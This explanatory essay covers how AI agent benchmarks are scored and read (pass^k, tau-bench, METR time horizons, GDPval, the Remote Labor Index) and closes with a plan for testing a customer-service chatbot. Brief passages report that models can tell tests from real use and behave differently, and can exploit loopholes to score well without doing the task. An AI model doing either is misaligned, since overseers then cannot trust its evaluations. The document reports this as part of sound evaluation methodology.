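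Yao and colleagues call their repeated-trial score pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The final score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. Of the 70 ways to choose four attempts, 15 include only successes, so its pass^4 is 21%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of the *k* attempts succeeds, and would give the agent 100%. As with Presto's drive-through orders, a customer who needs a flight changed usually gets one attempt, so pass@k would make the agent look too reliable.

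The repeated score also shows whether failures are spread evenly across tasks. An agent that randomly fails one attempt in ten, whatever the task, has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same 90% average but a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to use safely because its owner can find out which requests it fails and give those to staff.

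In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% of them eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2%. So GPT-4o could solve some tasks reliably, but many others only some of the time.

Newer models do much better. With the scoring error corrected, Yano and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 87% of the airline tasks and 81% of the retail ones in English, while a large Qwen model solved 98.5% of tasks about phone faults. A better model could score almost no higher on the phone tasks. Even a perfect model couldn't reliably score 100% on the airline and retail tasks, because about 10% of them were impossible or depended on luck. In one kind of faulty task, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which to use.

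*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder with a banking version in which agents must find the rules among 698 documents. The best model the researchers tested in March solved 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the best score for solving a task four times in a row was 13.4%. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers supplied exactly the right ones, the best single-attempt score rose to 39.7%, but only 26.8% of tasks were solved four times in a row. By December 2026, the top single-attempt score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max.

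Some of the banking agents' mistakes would be hard to notice in conversation. In one task, the system had shown the agent that a disputed payment was still under review. The customer then said that the bank had approved the dispute and asked for the money, and many agents paid without checking. In another, the customer asked for help with a disputed payment and for a higher credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the order mattered, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

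Simulated customers make such tests cheap to repeat, and they were fairly reliable here. Human reviewers found serious mistakes by the simulated customer in only four of 194 conversations. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack much of the slang, poor grammar and varied expertise of real ones.

The tasks may also leave out an important situation. The original data contain 500 customers, and no two have the same name and postcode. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that when researchers added a customer with the same name and postcode as an existing one, the agents' search tool returned only one of the two records, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong person's account. They stopped making this mistake when the tool returned both records. An agent could score well on the original tasks and still make it.

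### METR's task-length measure

Customer-service requests are short. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it calculates this in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an estimate.
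2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. A system with that horizon solves about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

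METR's tests are much better evidence of practical ability than a conversation, because the system has to produce something that works. METR also looks for runs in which the system scored well by exploiting a loophole. A forecaster who needs reliable work should use METR's 80% time horizon, which is shorter than its 50% horizon because it requires the system to succeed more often.

Tests have not kept pace with the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier chart suggested. The interval is so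 wide because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR responded in November 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

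Equal increases in the time horizon may not be equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the early points could be misled.

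The most important objection is that real work is messier. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, and the people who attempt them are new to the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with figures for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may explain part of the gap. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. An earlier METR trial with experienced developers showed that benefits in daily work can differ widely from what people expect.

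### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests AI on the kinds of work that people are paid for. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

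In the first results, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. These figures count ties in the model's favour, so 50% doesn't mean equality. Two equally good professionals who tied in a fifth of their comparisons would each score 60%.

GDPval's main weakness is that each task supplies the background material and asks for finished work in one attempt, but employees often have to find out what the client wants, notice a missing file, or revise a draft after criticism. The comparison with experts also becomes less useful for telling models apart as scores approach 100%. Artificial Analysis gives models web access and a computer terminal for the same tasks, and rates them by comparing their answers with one another. This method can still tell models apart when all of them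 are very good, but a model's rank doesn't by itself show whether it could replace a professional.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and video production. An AI system receives the freelancer's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

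The best system in the first results completed only 2.5% of the projects to that standard, or six projects. The next-best systems completed five, so the ranking meant very little. These results are too old to describe agents in late 2026, but they show that a test can be too hard to separate models well, just as it can be too easy. The all-or-nothing mark also gives no credit for incomplete work that a freelancer could finish in an hour. However, the index leaves out projects that require talking with the client, so freelance work might be harder for AI than these projects suggest.

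GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different impressions of AI's abilities within weeks of each other, though neither was necessarily wrong. GDPval used shorter tasks with the necessary context supplied, while the Remote Labor Index used whole projects, often with several kinds of files. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do "professional work" has to decide which benchmark's tasks are closer to the work in question.

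### Official guidance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. One reason is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. A model can also find a loophole that gives it a good score without doing the task. Policymakers therefore need to keep checking a system after release, even if it did well on earlier tests.

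In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on deciding what an automated benchmark is for, running it, and reporting the results. A companion NIST report on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

A score can vary little between runs and still be an imprecise estimate of performance on other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.7% of the 50 airline tasks in the Japanese version of tau-bench, and its score varied by only about two points between runs. If those tasks were a random sample of airline requests, the margin of error for all such requests could be as much as ten points either side. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't reduce that margin, because it wouldn't add any new requests. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues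 reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

The UK AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance from a model. The protocol treats this search as an experiment with its own controls. Good elicitation matters most for dangerous abilities, because a tester who uses a poor prompt may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, logs each run, which makes failed attempts easier to report.

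A company buying a chatbot, by contrast, needs to know how the product performs with the settings customers will get, not the best performance an expert could obtain.

### Checking whether a chatbot performs at staff level

Suppose a supplier has shown a company an impressive chat and says that its customer-service chatbot performs at staff level. The company's staff correctly resolve about 85% of chat requests. The company could check the claim like this:

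1. Before the test, publish a definition. Here, "staff level" means that the chatbot's success rate is no more than five percentage points below that of the staff.
2. Draw 1,600 requests at random from the past six months and assign half to the chatbot and half to staff. Testers play the customers, and neither the supplier nor the staff see the requests in advance.
3. Fix the version and settings of the chatbot. Count crashes and empty replies as failures.
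4. Give 200 of the requests to a simple program that searches the company's help pages, as a control.
5. Check the final database records, and have graders who don't know who answered check for false information and broken rules.
6. Have the chatbot attempt 100 of the requests eight times each, with the customer's wording changed.
7. Pay skilled testers to look for failures, for example by making false claims about a refund or using a name that two customers share. Report these results separately, because the requests are not a random sample.
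8. If the results are good, send a small random share of real customers to the chatbot, tell them that it is an AI, and compare how often they complain or have to contact the company again.

With 800 requests on each side, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points. With 100, it would be about ten, too wide to check a five-point limit. At ten minutes per request, the staff would need about 133 hours to answer all 800. Even with that many requests, a chatbot exactly as good as the staff would fail the test about one time in five.

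The table shows what the company could conclude from some possible results.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Testers can't tell the chatbot from staff | It writes like the staff. This doesn't show that it resolves requests. |
| The chatbot is 1 point worse, with an interval from 4.5 points worse to 2.5 better | It performs at staff level on this company's chat requests, by the agreed definition. |
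| It is 4 points worse, with an interval from 7.7 to 0.3 points worse | It is probably a little worse than staff. The test hasn't settled whether it meets the definition. |
| It is 10 points worse, with an interval from 13.9 to 6.1 points worse | The supplier's claim is false. The chatbot may still be useful for some kinds of request, if a new sample confirms this. |
| The help-page search does almost as well as the chatbot | Most requests are easy. The chatbot may suit the job, but the result says little about its wider ability. |
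| It resolves 85% of requests on one attempt but only 45% eight times running | Its results depend heavily on wording or luck. Someone should check actions that are hard to reverse. |
| It makes no serious errors in 800 requests | The true rate could still be nearly 0.5%, or about 460 errors in 100,000 requests. The company should limit the refunds it can give without approval. |
| It matches staff in the test, but real customers have to contact the company again more often | The test missed something important about real use. The company should find out what before sending it more customers. |

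Even the best of these results would support claims only about chat requests. To learn whether the chatbot could take over phone calls or train new colleagues, the company would have to sample those tasks too. It would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier changed the model or the company changed its rules.
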